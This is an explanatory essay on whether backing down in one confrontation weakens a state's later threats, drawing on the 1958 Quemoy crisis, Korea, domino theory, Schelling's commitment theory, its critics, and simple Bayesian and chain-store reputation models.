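# Reputation for Resolve: Does Backing Down Once Weaken Later Threats?

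## What do resolve, reputation and credibility mean?

A reputation for resolve is what others believe about an actor's willingness to bear the losses and risks of a fight, based on its past behavior. The idea is used mainly in the study of international politics, where scholars and officials have argued since the early Cold War about whether backing down in one confrontation makes a government's later threats harder to believe. Governments have acted on the view that it does. American officials took their country into the Vietnam War partly because they feared that abandoning South Vietnam would make their other anti-communist commitments less credible.

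The choice is easier to see in an earlier, smaller crisis. On August 23, 1958, Chinese Communist artillery opened fire on Quemoy, a Nationalist-held island about two miles off the mainland. Within three weeks the shelling had killed or wounded more than 1,000 people, and artillery and patrol boats were keeping supplies from a population of 125,000. The United States had a treaty with the Nationalist government on Taiwan, but it covered only Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores. A 1955 congressional resolution let the president defend Quemoy if he judged it necessary for Taiwan's defense.

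Few people in Washington thought Quemoy was worth much in itself. During an earlier round of shelling in 1954, the Army chief of staff advised that the offshore islands were not essential to defending Taiwan, according to State Department records. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote at the time, in the State Department's *Memorandum Prepared by the Secretary of State*, that Quemoy could not be held indefinitely without a general war with China. By September 1958, senior officials had agreed that holding it against a full assault would eventually require nuclear weapons.

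President Dwight Eisenhower decided to defend Quemoy anyway. In his *Radio and Television Report to the American People*, Eisenhower (1958) said that "no American boy will be asked by me to fight just for Quemoy." His reason was that a show of timidity would surely lead the Chinese and Soviet leaders to move more aggressively against the United States and its friends in the western Pacific, as the retreats of the 1930s had encouraged Hitler.

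American warships escorted supply convoys, and the bombardment eased in October. According to the State Department's history of the crises, the two Chinese sides eventually settled into shelling each other's garrisons on alternate days. Eisenhower did not retreat, so nobody found out what effect a retreat would have had. He may have been right that the Chinese leaders would have drawn a lesson about Taiwan, Korea or Berlin. They might instead have concluded only that Americans did not want to fight a nuclear war over a small island two miles from China, which they could already have guessed. Scholars disagree about which of these better describes how observers think.

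### The terms

A *threat* is a declaration, in words or by conduct, that one actor will harm another unless the other complies. *Deterrence* uses a threat to keep an adversary from doing something. *Compellence* uses a threat to make an adversary do something, such as halt an attack or give back territory. In *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Herter to Secretary of State Dulles*, Herter proposed in August 1958 to warn Beijing that an attempt to seize the islands would risk American military countermeasures. He was proposing a deterrent threat, which he added carried "terribly serious risks". A demand that the Chinese stop the shelling or face bombing would have been compellent.

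*Resolve* is an actor's willingness to bear the costs and risks of a fight to get what it wants in a dispute. Nobody can observe it directly, and outsiders may be unable to establish it even afterwards. Morton Halperin, who wrote a classified study of the Quemoy crisis for the RAND Corporation, could say only that Eisenhower "appeared to be ready" to use nuclear weapons in the National Security Archive's *Morton Halperin Looks Back on His Taiwan Strait Crisis Study* (2021). Resolve also varies with the dispute. A government that would accept enormous losses to defend its capital may accept almost none for an outlying island. People who say that a country "lacks resolve" often treat its willingness in one dispute as a lasting trait that it would show in all of them, and much of the argument about reputation is over whether that inference is justified.

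*Credibility* is how likely others think it is that a particular threat or promise will be carried out. The same government can therefore make one threat that is credible and another that is not. Observers can base their estimate on many things, including the forces available, the value of what is at stake and the costs of acting. A reputation for resolve may also contribute, but it may not be necessary. On a Cato Institute podcast, the political scientist Joshua Byun used survey data to argue that a country can be credible without one.

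*Reputation* here means a belief about an actor's character that others form from its past actions. Maeda Yuji gives a similar definition in *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a review for NIDS, the Japanese defense ministry's research institute. He adds that such a belief need not be accurate and can outlast the circumstances that produced it.

Suppose an observer knows the present balance of forces and the present stakes, uses them to estimate how likely a threat is to be carried out, and then learns how the threatener behaved in earlier disputes. The disagreement is over whether the estimate changes. If it does, reputation is contributing to credibility. If it doesn't, the past conduct was either uninformative or already reflected in what the observer knew.

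### One actor, several reputations

A reputation is a belief held by observers, and observers differ. Maeda says that others hold an actor's reputation and the actor does not own it. A question about America's reputation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies with whom.

Quemoy is a good example, since the allies did not see it as Eisenhower hoped. Senator Theodore Green had warned him that in a war over the island the United States would have no allies "in fact or in heart." Eisenhower replied in *Letter to Senator Theodore Francis Green* (1958) that most of them would be appalled if the United States were "spinelessly to retreat." The Spectator (1958) urged the British government to talk the Americans out of defending the islands, because Britain regarded them as legally part of Communist China. The Press' *Crisis over Quemoy* (1958) reported that British trade union leaders wanted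 the government to go further and make clear that Britain would stay out of any such war. A reader of The Spectator who watched the United States stand firm might well have thought it more resolute, but might also have thought it reckless and a less comfortable ally. Nationalist leaders on Taiwan, who were pressing for a larger American role, had reason to find the same conduct reassuring.

Observers can also hold separate beliefs about an actor's different traits, for example that a government is resolute but militarily incompetent, or irresolute but honest about what it will do. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler argue in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books, that scholars have focused on resolve to the exclusion of other important reputations and still know too little about the psychology of observers.

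### Four claims that writers often run together

When a politician says that "credibility is at stake," the phrase can carry any of four claims:

- Leaders care about their reputation for resolve.
- Observers draw inferences about an actor's resolve from its past conduct.
- Those inferences change what the observers do.
- The change is large enough to be worth the cost of fighting.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Eisenhower's speech and letter are excellent evidence that leaders care about reputation, but even an archive full of such documents would not show what Mao Zedong would have inferred from a retreat. An experiment might find that people rate a country as less resolute after it backs down, which would support the claim about inferences. But the same people might still ignore their rating when deciding whether to attack, because the balance of forces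 mattered more to them.

Even if countries that back down face more challenges later, a damaged reputation may not be the cause. Observers may have lowered their opinion of those countries' resolve. But the countries may instead have backed down because they were weak, and attracted challengers because they were still weak, without anyone drawing inferences from their past conduct.

Policy depends on whether the reputational harm from yielding outweighs the harm from fighting, and nobody has the numbers needed to settle that. As an invented example, suppose that yielding on an island would raise the chance of one further challenge from 20 to 25 percent, and that such a challenge would do the government 100 units of harm. Standing firm then prevents 5 units of harm on average. If the island is worth 2 units and fighting does 30 units of harm, the government should not fight, even though leaders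 care about reputation, observers draw inferences from a retreat, and those inferences change behavior. But if yielding would raise the risk by the same amount on each of twenty separate commitments, standing firm prevents 100 units of harm on average, and fighting is worthwhile. A person can therefore accept that reputational effects exist and still reject nearly every war fought for their sake. That person would disagree with Eisenhower about how widely the effects spread.

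A public dispute between political scientists shows how easily different claims about credibility get confused. One scholar had concluded from research on American threats that the fixation on credibility was unnecessary. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo answered in War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth* that countries which act irresolutely are more likely to face new challenges, though they allowed that policymakers may at times overestimate the importance of reputation. The first scholar replied in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that she had tested a much narrower claim, that failing to follow through on past commitments makes later threats ineffective. In *The Credibility Myth Revisited* she also objected that their study did not measure reputation. She has a point, since a record of who challenged whom does not directly show what anyone believed. Both sides'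 findings could still be true, because a country could attract more challenges after a retreat and yet find that its threats, once issued, work as well as before.

### Before a challenge and during one

That possibility depends on a distinction between two kinds of deterrence. *General deterrence* prevents a challenge from arising. *Immediate deterrence* stops or limits one already under way. At Quemoy, general deterrence failed on August 23, when the shelling began. The American statements and convoys of the following weeks were attempts at immediate deterrence, aimed at preventing a landing, and no landing took place.

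A reputation for resolve might matter a great deal for preventing a crisis and little for prevailing in one. Before a crisis, a would-be challenger has few signals about the particular dispute, so the defending government's record may weigh heavily in its decision. Once the crisis has begun, the challenger can observe military movements and official warnings, which may outweigh its earlier beliefs. The challengers who reach that stage are also an unusual group, since those impressed by the defender's reputation have mostly been deterred already. A historian who studies only crises will therefore see reputation where it is least effective and miss the crises it prevented. But a prevented crisis is hard to tell apart from a case in which nobody wanted to attack, so the absence of a crisis is not enough to show that reputation worked.

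### How far a reputation might carry

*Transfer* is how informative conduct in one dispute is about conduct in another, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). It need not be the same for every pair of disputes. Transfer might be higher when the later dispute involves the same adversary, who saw the earlier conduct at first hand. It might also be higher within the same region, where the military position and the interests at stake are similar, or over the same issue, such as a border or an alliance promise. It might be higher while the same leader holds office, if observers think resolve belongs to the leader personally. Time probably matters too. Most scholars assume that reputations fade, but Maeda notes that nobody has established how fast or along what curve.

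Cold War officials tended to assume high transfer along all these dimensions. In a September 1954 memorandum printed in the State Department's records, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted that a decision to fight for the Nationalists would help the United States first with the Chinese, then elsewhere in the Far East, and ultimately across the globe. Eisenhower's lesson from the 1930s also combined near and far cases. Hitler repeatedly tested the same European governments, so he had many chances to learn about them. But Eisenhower put Japan's seizure of Manchuria in the same series, and for that to have emboldened Hitler, he would have had to draw lessons from the response to a different adversary on another continent.

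The two crises over Quemoy are about as closely matched as one could ask for. In January 1955 Congress and Eisenhower announced that they would stand behind the Nationalists, and by Eisenhower's account the Chinese then broke off their attack. Three and a half years later, with the same adversary, islands and American president, the shelling resumed. The stand of 1955 may have deterred the Chinese for several years and then lost its effect. Or the Chinese leaders may have learned very little from it, since the resolution had left Quemoy's status vague and they still thought it worth testing the American response. A single case cannot settle which reading is right, but it does show that even nearly identical circumstances do not guarantee a lasting lesson.

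### The two camps

Most recent research is about when a reputation matters, and Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler see this as a step toward consensus that reputation does matter. Two older positions still shape the debate.

The first position holds that commitments are interdependent, meaning that how a government acts on one changes what others expect it to do about separate ones. Standing firm against one challenger discourages both that challenger and third parties who were watching, and giving way invites challenges from both. The economist Thomas Schelling, the position's best-known advocate, called a reputation for action "one of the few things worth fighting over." People who hold this view don't think the small value of a place like Quemoy is a reason to abandon it.

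The second camp holds that observers judge each threat mostly on its own circumstances. In its best-known version, Daryl Press's *current-calculus theory*, credibility depends on present power and interests and not on past conduct. Others reach similar advice through psychology. Jonathan Mercer, for example, argues that governments cannot reliably earn a reputation for resolve by fighting for one. Shiping Tang called leaders' preoccupation with reputation for resolve a "cult." On this view, if Eisenhower had given up Quemoy, Chinese leaders would still have judged his promise to defend Taiwan by the strength of the Seventh Fleet and by how much Taiwan mattered to the United States.

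## Why did Cold War strategists treat every commitment as linked?

American officials linked their commitments partly because they had made more of them than they could defend on the spot. Before the Second World War the United States had almost no alliances and rarely had to worry about whether others believed its promises to fight abroad. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) explains that after 1945 Washington wanted to keep Soviet power out of much of the world, but American voters would not pay for a wartime-sized army and the United Nations could not enforce anyone's promises. Once the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, defending an ally could also lead to the destruction of American cities, and a Soviet leader could reasonably doubt that any president would accept that to protect Hamburg. The safety of such places therefore depended heavily on what Soviet leaders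 expected Americans to do, and officials came to protect those expectations almost as carefully as territory.

### Truman and Korea

When North Korean troops invaded the South on June 25, 1950, American policy did not make clear how the United States would respond. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had described a defense perimeter that left out South Korea, but he had also said that the United States had obligations through the United Nations. Within days, President Harry Truman sent American forces to fight in Korea.

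According to the Korean War Legacy Project, Truman used a globe to explain his thinking on Korea to his staff. He pointed to the Middle East and told them that the Soviet Union would start trouble there if the United States wasn't careful. He said that if Americans were "tough enough now," as they had been in Greece three years earlier, the Soviets "won't take any next steps."

Treating the American response in Korea as a test of commitments elsewhere rested on three assumptions. Soviet leaders had to be behind the attack, or at least watching closely. They had to read the response as a sign of what Americans would do thousands of miles away, in countries with different neighbors and different value to the United States, and they had to act on that reading. Truman did believe that Moscow was involved. The US National Archives' *Teaching With Documents* describes the invasion as he saw it,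 as part of a larger communist plan. That belief mattered to the argument because a single opponent behind every challenge would see and remember every response.

Truman had other reasons too. His administration wanted to shore up its anticommunist credentials at home. The State Department's *Korean Situation* (1950), the record of his meeting with advisers on the evening of June 25, shows that General Omar Bradley first read out a memorandum from General Douglas MacArthur on the importance of keeping Formosa (Taiwan) out of communist hands. Formosa could be important for its position, regardless of what anyone thought of American resolve.

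*The Korean Situation*, a CIA report of June 30, 1950, listed Southeast Asia, Iran, Yugoslavia, Greece and Germany as the areas most immediately affected, and warned that an American defeat would have far-reaching implications. North Korea's army could not threaten Greece, so the war must have mattered there for another reason, possibly America's reputation for resolve. But the CIA's analysts also expected Moscow to make the war as costly as possible for the United States, and American troops stuck in Korea could not be sent to Greece even if nobody's opinion of American resolve had changed.

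### Two kinds of domino

President Eisenhower gave the idea its famous image in April 1954. French forces were losing their war in Indochina to Ho Chi Minh's communists, and a reporter asked him why Indochina mattered. In *The President's News Conference* (1954), he first cited tin, tungsten and rubber, then said that Asia had already lost some 450 million people to communist dictatorship. Finally, he described the "falling domino" principle, that if the first domino in a row is knocked over, the last will certainly go over very quickly. After Indochina he listed Burma, Thailand, the "Peninsula" and Indonesia. Their loss, he said, would outflank the island chain from Japan through Formosa to the Philippines, threaten Australia and New Zealand, and leave Japan with only communist countries to trade with.

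The idea was older than the image of falling dominoes. The Nation, a left-wing magazine that later opposed the Vietnam War, endorsed intervention in Korea in 1950. In *June 27, 1950* (2015), its editors were astonished that their predecessors had taken the domino theory for granted.

Eisenhower's answer described what might be called *local dominoes* and did not mention reputation. A loss changes conditions nearby because the winner gains bases, food, recruits and a border to move weapons across, and insurgents next door take heart. *Reputational dominoes* fall because a loss changes what people believe about the defender, and they can act on that belief anywhere. If everybody already knew exactly how resolute the United States was, a defeat would teach them nothing about its resolve, so no reputational dominoes would fall. Local dominoes would still fall, because a communist Indochina would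 still share a border with Thailand.

The remedies differ as well. A government worried about local dominoes can abandon Indochina and build a stronger line in Thailand, but this does nothing for its reputation and might harm it. It can try to limit the reputational damage by persuading observers that Indochina was an unusual case, but that won't stop weapons from crossing the Thai border. Some cases are hard to classify. Thai insurgents encouraged by a communist victory next door may have learned that guerrilla war works, or they may have learned that Americans don't rescue their friends in Southeast Asia, which is a lesson about resolve, though one confined to their own region.

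Secretary of State Dulles had described the stakes in similar terms a week before the news conference. According to the summary in *Pentagon Papers Part V A Vol IB*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, his main concerns were the danger to nearby countries, the loss of food supplies for Japan and India, and Indochina's location and military bases.

Eisenhower then refused to say whether the United States would fight alone in Indochina, the first domino, as a last resort. A State Department *Editorial Note* records that on April 29 he spoke of steering between the unacceptable and the unattainable. He decided against rescuing the besieged French army at Dien Bien Phu, which surrendered in May. Four years later, he cited reputation as a reason to defend Quemoy, which had little tin or tungsten. By then he had the Taiwan treaty and the 1955 resolution to uphold.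 The comparison is only suggestive, but Eisenhower seems to have worried most about reputation where he had already staked it.

### Schelling's argument

Thomas Schelling explained why staking a reputation for resolve should matter. He made the classic case that commitments are interdependent in "The Art of Commitment," the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966).

Schelling begins with the difference between defending one's own country and defending another. Nobody doubted that Americans would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that Americans would defend France. A government can announce that it will fight for a distant country, but adversaries know it may prefer not to when the moment comes. To be believed, it has to make failing to fight worse for itself than fighting.

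A government can make it harder to back down by stationing soldiers where they would be attacked. The 7,000 American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote that they could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end there. A government can also pledge its reputation, which is how Schelling read the 1955 congressional resolution on Formosa. In his view, Congress was publicly creating a new obligation rather than reporting an existing one, so that China and the Soviet Union would know that the United States could no longer back down without an intolerable loss of prestige.

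A pledge of reputation binds a government only if breaking it would hurt that government, and Schelling thought it would do so by making the government's other threats less credible. He argued that the United States had to react in one place because otherwise the Soviets would not believe that it would react in another.

An example with invented numbers shows why he saw this link as useful as well as burdensome. The island is again worth 2 units to its defender, and a war over it would do the defender 30 units of damage. If nothing else is at stake, a threat to fight for the island is a bluff, and an attacker who knows the numbers will attack. But if giving up the island would also do 40 units of damage to the defender's other commitments, the defender would lose 42 by retreating and 30 by fighting, so he will fight. An attacker who understands this and doesn't want a war will leave the island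 alone, so the link protects a nearly worthless place without any fighting. The danger is that the attacker underestimates the damage to the other commitments. If he thinks it would be only 10, he will expect the defender to retreat and lose 12 rather than fight and lose 30, and he will attack a defender who is going to fight.

Schelling illustrated linkage with a joke about California. If the United States let the Soviets have California, he wrote, it could not persuade them that Oregon, Florida or eventually his own Cambridge was any different. If Americans then fought with full force when the Soviets reached for Texas, the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise." The joke also gives a second argument for linkage, which has little to do with courage. A country's conduct shows where it draws its lines, so giving up one line without a fight may mislead its adversary about the next.

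He thought the United States' reputation mattered most among Soviet and Chinese leaders. In his view, it would be bad for Europeans or Latin Americans to think the country cowardly, but far worse for Moscow to think so. He considered this kind of "face" worth fighting over. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that the United States had lost thirty thousand dead in Korea to save face, not to save South Korea for the South Koreans, and that it was "undoubtedly worth it."

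Linkage could protect Pakistan only if abandoning it would make the Soviets lose respect for American commitments elsewhere. The Americans had to know this, and the Soviets had to know that they knew. If Soviet leaders judged each country on its own merits, abandoning Pakistan would not weaken American credibility in Berlin, and the pledge would add nothing to Pakistan's safety. Schelling recognized this problem, writing that in a way the Soviets themselves created the link and that neither side fully controlled what the Soviets expected. But he offered very little evidence about what they did expect.

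### How commitments come apart

Schelling thought that some commitments were stronger than others and that a government could make too many. If Congress passed a resolution for every small place it wanted the Soviets to leave alone, he warned, it would "cheapen the currency." He thought no number of treaties would identify Americans with Pakistan as closely as with Britain. Other commitments existed without any treaty, as when the United States backed India after China attacked it in 1962. He also thought a country could benefit from a reputation for something other than perfect reliability. When a commitment is too vague to honor exactly, a country may do well to be known for occasionally reacting when it need not.

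He spent several pages on how to get out of commitments, and they make his theory look much less rigid than the California example does.

A government can narrow a commitment with the least damage to its reputation before anyone challenges it. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, the United States interpreted its obligations as not requiring force. This did some damage because some people had expected more. Schelling thought the wall would have been less embarrassing if Washington had foreseen it and prepared for it diplomatically, because a government's reputation suffers only when it disappoints an expectation.

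A government can try to redefine a dispute after a crisis has started. In September 1962 the Soviet government warned that an attack on Cuba would be the beginning of war. When President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade in October, he described it as a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Soviet missiles. The Soviet government replied by accusing the United States of piracy and of dictating policy to Cuba. Schelling read this as an attempt to present the crisis as a Caribbean dispute, so that Moscow would not have to treat the blockade as a challenge to itself.

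A government usually cannot escape a commitment just by disavowing it. Dulles could not have freed the United States from defending Quemoy in 1958 by announcing that the island wasn't worth fighting over. If governments could cancel commitments that easily, nobody would believe them. Schelling thought that China understood this and kept up the pressure on Quemoy so that an American withdrawal would look like a defeat. He also remarked that almost everyone in America would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk the island. That loss would not have hurt America's reputation, because the damage comes from yielding to an opponent's pressure. The domino image, in which any loss topples the next piece, misses this distinction.

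A state can also uncouple its adversary's commitments. Westerners had talked for years as if China and every Soviet satellite were as much a part of the Soviet homeland as Siberia. Schelling thought this talk had given Moscow a credible threat to defend all of them, and that it would have been wiser to treat China separately from the start.

Reiter, looking back at the same crises, goes much further. He argues that states avoid tying their hands at all, because being dragged into the wrong war would be so harmful, and that Americans made flexible commitments throughout the Cold War. The Formosa resolution supports him at least as well as it supports Schelling. It permitted the president to defend Quemoy without obliging him to. An American withdrawal would therefore not have broken the commitment, and an observer who had read the resolution might have learned little from it.

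### Did the critics attack a caricature?

Scholars who doubt that reputation matters usually argue against Schelling, and the Syria crisis brought this debate into the newspapers in 2013. President Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, and that August the Syrian military killed some 1,400 people with sarin gas. Commentators who opposed air strikes cited Hopf, Mercer and Press as proof that not enforcing the red line would not harm American credibility.

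John Mitton replied in *Selling Schelling Short* (2015) that these scholars had refuted a claim Schelling never made, that past conduct alone determines credibility. Schelling had written that the value of face "is not absolute" and that face is not always worth preserving. Mitton also thinks the critics turned remarks about one rivalry into a general law. In one of his examples, a scholar quoted Schelling on what Soviet leaders expected, then paraphrased him as describing potential attackers in general.

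Mitton draws the general theory from Schelling's earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which treats crises as a kind of bargaining. A union that negotiates with many employers can plausibly refuse a concession by arguing that the others would all demand it too, but a company with one plant and one union has no such argument. Schelling called a related case "continuous negotiations", in which the same two parties expect to bargain again over other matters, so each can say it must stand firm now to protect its reputation with the other. Mitton concludes that reputation should count most between the same adversaries, and next most in crises that closely resemble each other. On this reading, Iran might have learned something from American conduct in Syria, but Russia should have learned very little from it about Ukraine.

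Mitton is right that Schelling qualified his claim, but he narrows it too far to be convincing. Schelling restricted the audience to a few communist leaders, but he included commitments all over the world. He thought that helping India against China would preserve confidence in American deterrence "all the way around the world to Europe." So it is fair to ask whether Soviet leaders who watched Americans lose in one region doubted them in another. Mitton also argues that the American threat to strike in 2013 made later threats to Syria more credible, but he relies on logic and doesn't show what the Syrian president believed. He acknowledges compelling evidence that someone, probably the government, used chlorine as a weapon there in 2014.

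Officials did not need Schelling's influence to hold the extreme view that every commitment was linked. Mitton quotes Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War, who argued that if the American commitment became unreliable, the communist world would draw conclusions that would almost certainly lead to catastrophic war. Schelling did advise the Pentagon on Vietnam, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, but he later said his theories never directly influenced American policy.

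### What Soviet leaders concluded

In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), the political scientist Ted Hopf used Soviet leaders, the audience Schelling cared about, to test the claim that commitments are interdependent. The book covers American policy in the Third World from 1965 to 1990. If the claim is right, Soviet leaders should have treated each American defeat there as a lesson about American resolve in general. Hopf coded the lessons that Soviet leaders and foreign-policy specialists drew publicly, in speeches and in print, after American gains and after losses such as Vietnam and Angola.

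American defeats encouraged Soviet leaders about the prospects of revolutionary movements elsewhere in the Third World. But Soviet leaders did not conclude that the United States would abandon Western Europe or its allies in East Asia, which Rusk and others had feared most. The transfer of reputation from the Third World to the main alliances was close to zero, while transfer between one poor country and another may have been higher. Even that is uncertain, since optimism about revolutions can come from a low opinion of American resolve or from a high opinion of revolutionaries.

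The finding fits Schelling's view better than one might expect. He held that some places had acquired something like California's status through treaties, troops and long association, and that Western Europe was the best example. But the finding weakens the practical advice that officials took from him, that Americans had to fight in places of little value so that Moscow would keep believing they would defend places like Germany.

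Public statements are imperfect evidence because Soviet leaders did not say everything they thought. A general who wanted a bigger budget had reason to describe the United States as dangerous, whatever he privately made of its defeat in Vietnam, while a party leader addressing foreign communists had reason to boast that the Americans were in retreat. The evidence is somewhat more reliable because these biases don't all push in one direction and the statements span twenty-five years and many speakers. Records of what the leaders said to each other would still be better evidence.

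Soviet records that became available after the Cold War offer some support for Truman's view that commitments were linked. In a Communist Party summary of Joseph Stalin's talks with the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung in the spring of 1950, Stalin points out that the Americans had left China and had not dared to challenge its new communist rulers by force. He was using American conduct in China to predict American conduct in Korea. He also cited the new alliance with China and the Soviet atomic bomb, so reputation was at most one part of his reasoning. He remained cautious, telling Kim to get Mao Zedong's agreement and ruling out sending Soviet troops. Reputation was also especially likely to carry over in this case, because China and Korea are neighbors, Truman was president throughout, and the communist victory in China was only months old.

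## When does one retreat make the next challenge more likely?

Stalin took American restraint in China as evidence of how the United States would act in Korea. A small model with invented numbers shows how much a challenger in his position could reasonably learn from one episode, and when that would be enough to make him attack.

Suppose there are two *types* of defender, resolute and irresolute, and outsiders can only guess which type a defender is. Resolute defenders stand firm in 90 percent of their disputes and irresolute ones in 30 percent. Neither type always acts the same way, because governments care more about some disputes than others. A challenger who knows nothing else about a defender thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it is resolute, so he expects it to stand firm with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.54.

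When the defender backs down, the challenger revises its estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Out of 100 such defenders, 40 are resolute and 4 of those back down, while 60 are irresolute and 42 of those back down. Only 4 of the 46 defenders who back down are resolute, so the chance that this defender is resolute falls from 0.40 to 4/46, or about 0.087. If the defender had stood firm, it would have been one of 36 resolute and 18 irresolute defenders, and the chance would have risen to 36/54, or about 0.667.

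If the same odds of standing firm apply in the next dispute, the challenger's forecast changes as follows:

| What the challenger has seen | Chance the defender is resolute | Chance it stands firm next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| A retreat | 0.087 | 0.35 |
| A stand | 0.667 | 0.70 |

Whether the new estimate leads to a challenge depends on what the challenger stands to gain and lose. If he would gain as much from a concession as he would lose from a fight, he challenges when he puts the chance that the defender will stand firm below 0.5. Here the retreat lowers his estimate from 0.54 to 0.35, so it causes the challenge.

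Other challengers react differently to the same retreat. A challenger who would gain twice as much from a concession as he would lose from a fight attacks whenever the chance that the defender stands firm is below 0.67, so he would have attacked even without the retreat. One who would gain only half as much as he would lose attacks only if that chance is below 0.33, so he doesn't attack even after the retreat. With these numbers, a retreat matters only to challengers whose gain from a concession is between about 0.54 and 1.17 times their loss from a fight. Military power and the value of the stakes determine which challengers fall in that range, which is one reason a retreat could damage a reputation and still cause few new challenges.

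The defender's earlier reputation matters too. If the challenger had started out 90 percent sure that the defender was resolute, a retreat would have lowered his estimate of the chance that the defender would stand firm only from 0.84 to 0.64, and he would still have stayed away. If he had started out 10 percent sure, he would have attacked at the outset, and it would have taken two stands in a row to change his mind. *Deterrence and Perception*, by Jervis, reached similar conclusions from psychology. Jervis reasoned that because people hold on to their images of others, a state known for firmness can safely avoid some confrontations, while a state known for weakness has to run an obviously high risk or fight a costly conflict to change its image. He added that nobody had tested these propositions.

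### How much transfer does the argument need?

The table assumes that the next dispute tests exactly the same trait as the last one, which is usually false. A government that backs down over distant islands may still stand firm over its own border. To account for this, the model can include the transfer scale introduced earlier as a number *r* from 0 to 1. One way to interpret *r* is as the probability that the defender's type is the same in both disputes. With probability 1 − *r*, the second dispute involves different motives, and the challenger returns to his original estimate of the defender's type.

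After a retreat, the forecast chance that the defender stands firm next time is 0.54 − 0.188*r*. The retreat changes nothing at *r* = 0 and lowers the forecast to 0.35 at *r* = 1. The evenly balanced challenger attacks when the forecast is below 0.5, which happens when *r* is greater than about 0.21.

That is not much transfer, but he was already close to attacking. A challenger who gains only two-thirds as much from a concession as he loses from a fight attacks only if he puts the chance of resistance below 0.4, and *r* must exceed about 0.75 for one retreat to make him attack. So the Cold War claim that any retreat would bring challenges everywhere holds only if transfer is high between very different places or nearly every challenger is already close to attacking. Officials like Rusk assumed high transfer and rarely asked how close the challengers were. The critics assume that *r* is close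 to zero once a challenger has taken account of the power and interests at hand. Hopf's evidence on Soviet leaders suggests a low *r* between the Third World and Western Europe. Transfer would be highest when the same decision rule was applied again to the same kind of dispute, as might happen with two copies of one AI agent.

Jervis pointed out that deterrence theory depends on observers making "relatively context-free judgments of credibility," so that a state's behavior in one situation strongly affects how they expect it to behave in others. Otherwise, a state gains no extra credibility by staking its reputation on an unimportant country, but it can also abandon that country without being doubted elsewhere.

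Jervis gave the example of the failed American attempt in 1980 to rescue the hostages in Iran. Observers probably concluded that the United States would try something similar if another country took its citizens prisoner. Some supporters of the raid hoped it would also make American threats and promises more believable in general, but Jervis found little evidence that anyone drew this larger conclusion. Washington's main worry about the raid had been hostile opinion in the Third World, and a government that will defy Third World opinion may or may not be willing to risk war with the Soviet Union.

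Even with full transfer, what a challenger learns from a retreat depends on what was at stake. Suppose resolute defenders would fight over a nearly worthless island only 20 percent of the time, and irresolute ones 5 percent. Because almost every defender would give up the island, a retreat lowers the chance that the defender is resolute only from 0.4 to 0.36, and the chance that it would fight in an ordinary dispute from 0.54 to 0.52. The evenly balanced challenger still would not issue a challenge. A stand over the island would raise the chance of a fight in an ordinary dispute to about 0.74, more than a stand in an ordinary dispute would.

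On this reasoning, the critics would be right that abandoning a place like Quemoy does little harm to a government's reputation, and the Cold War strategists would be right that fighting for it makes an impression. But a retreat is stronger evidence of weak resolve after a public pledge to defend the island, because a resolute government will probably fight more often once it has promised to. By making such pledges, a government can create much of the reputational danger it then cites as a reason to fight.

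The Vietnam War gave observers evidence of both standing firm and backing down. As Jervis pointed out, they could focus on the eventual American defeat or on the years Americans had spent fighting for a country of little intrinsic value. In the model, a defender who stands firm once and then backs down has a 0.22 chance of being resolute, which is lower than the initial 0.4 but higher than the 0.087 that would follow from backing down at once. The model does not show whether that difference justified the war.

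### When fighting for reputation pays

So far the defender has behaved according to its type without thinking about the audience. Now let it choose strategically. It knows that a retreat may bring further challenges, and it can fight today to prevent them. Fighting for reputation pays when

*c* < *n* × *d*

where *c* is the net cost of fighting now, *n* is the number of future disputes in which a retreat would bring a challenge that would not otherwise come, and *d* is the loss from each of those extra challenges.

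The net cost is the damage from the war minus the value of whatever the defender keeps by fighting. The earlier island is worth 2 units and defending it does 30 units of damage, so *c* is 28. If the defender would lose 10 units in each extra challenge, fighting is worthwhile only if it prevents at least three.

The hard part is counting *n*. A government with twenty commitments should count only those where transfer is high enough, and the challenger close enough to attacking, that this one retreat would cause a challenge. It should give up the island if there are two such commitments and fight if there are five. When a retreat would only make a challenge somewhat more likely, the government should count the dispute as a fraction. Cold War officials and their critics could agree on the inequality and still disagree about almost every war, because they would put different numbers into it.

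The reasoning comes from economic models of a chain store that starts price wars to frighten off local competitors. Reinhard Selten introduced these models, and Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed them. Applied to states, they also show why the person deciding has to care enough about the future. In one version of Kreps and Wilson's model, the defender loses 1 unit by fighting and gains *a* units in each period when nobody challenges it. A defender that isn't naturally tough gives in to the first challenge if it values the next period at less than 1/(*a* + 1) of the present one, which is a third when *a* is 2. A leader who expects to lose office next year may therefore have little reason to fight for a reputation that his successor will enjoy, unless he cares about the country's interests after he is gone.

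The number of disputes left also matters. In the last one, fighting for reputation is pointless because there are no later challengers to deter. Kreps and Wilson found that before then, very little doubt about the defender's motives is enough to make reputation powerful. In their example, if challengers think there is one chance in a thousand that the defender prefers fighting, they stay away as long as more than ten rounds remain, because they know that even a defender who dislikes fighting will fight to hide it.

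Real disputes differ from this model in important ways. Its tough defenders never retreat, so a single retreat proves that a defender isn't tough. Kreps and Wilson admitted that this makes reputation very easy to lose, and therefore more valuable. They also suspected that a theorist could get almost any result from a model like theirs by choosing the right small doubt to build into it. The model shows that fighting for reputation can be rational, which some had doubted, but it gives no estimate of how often it is.

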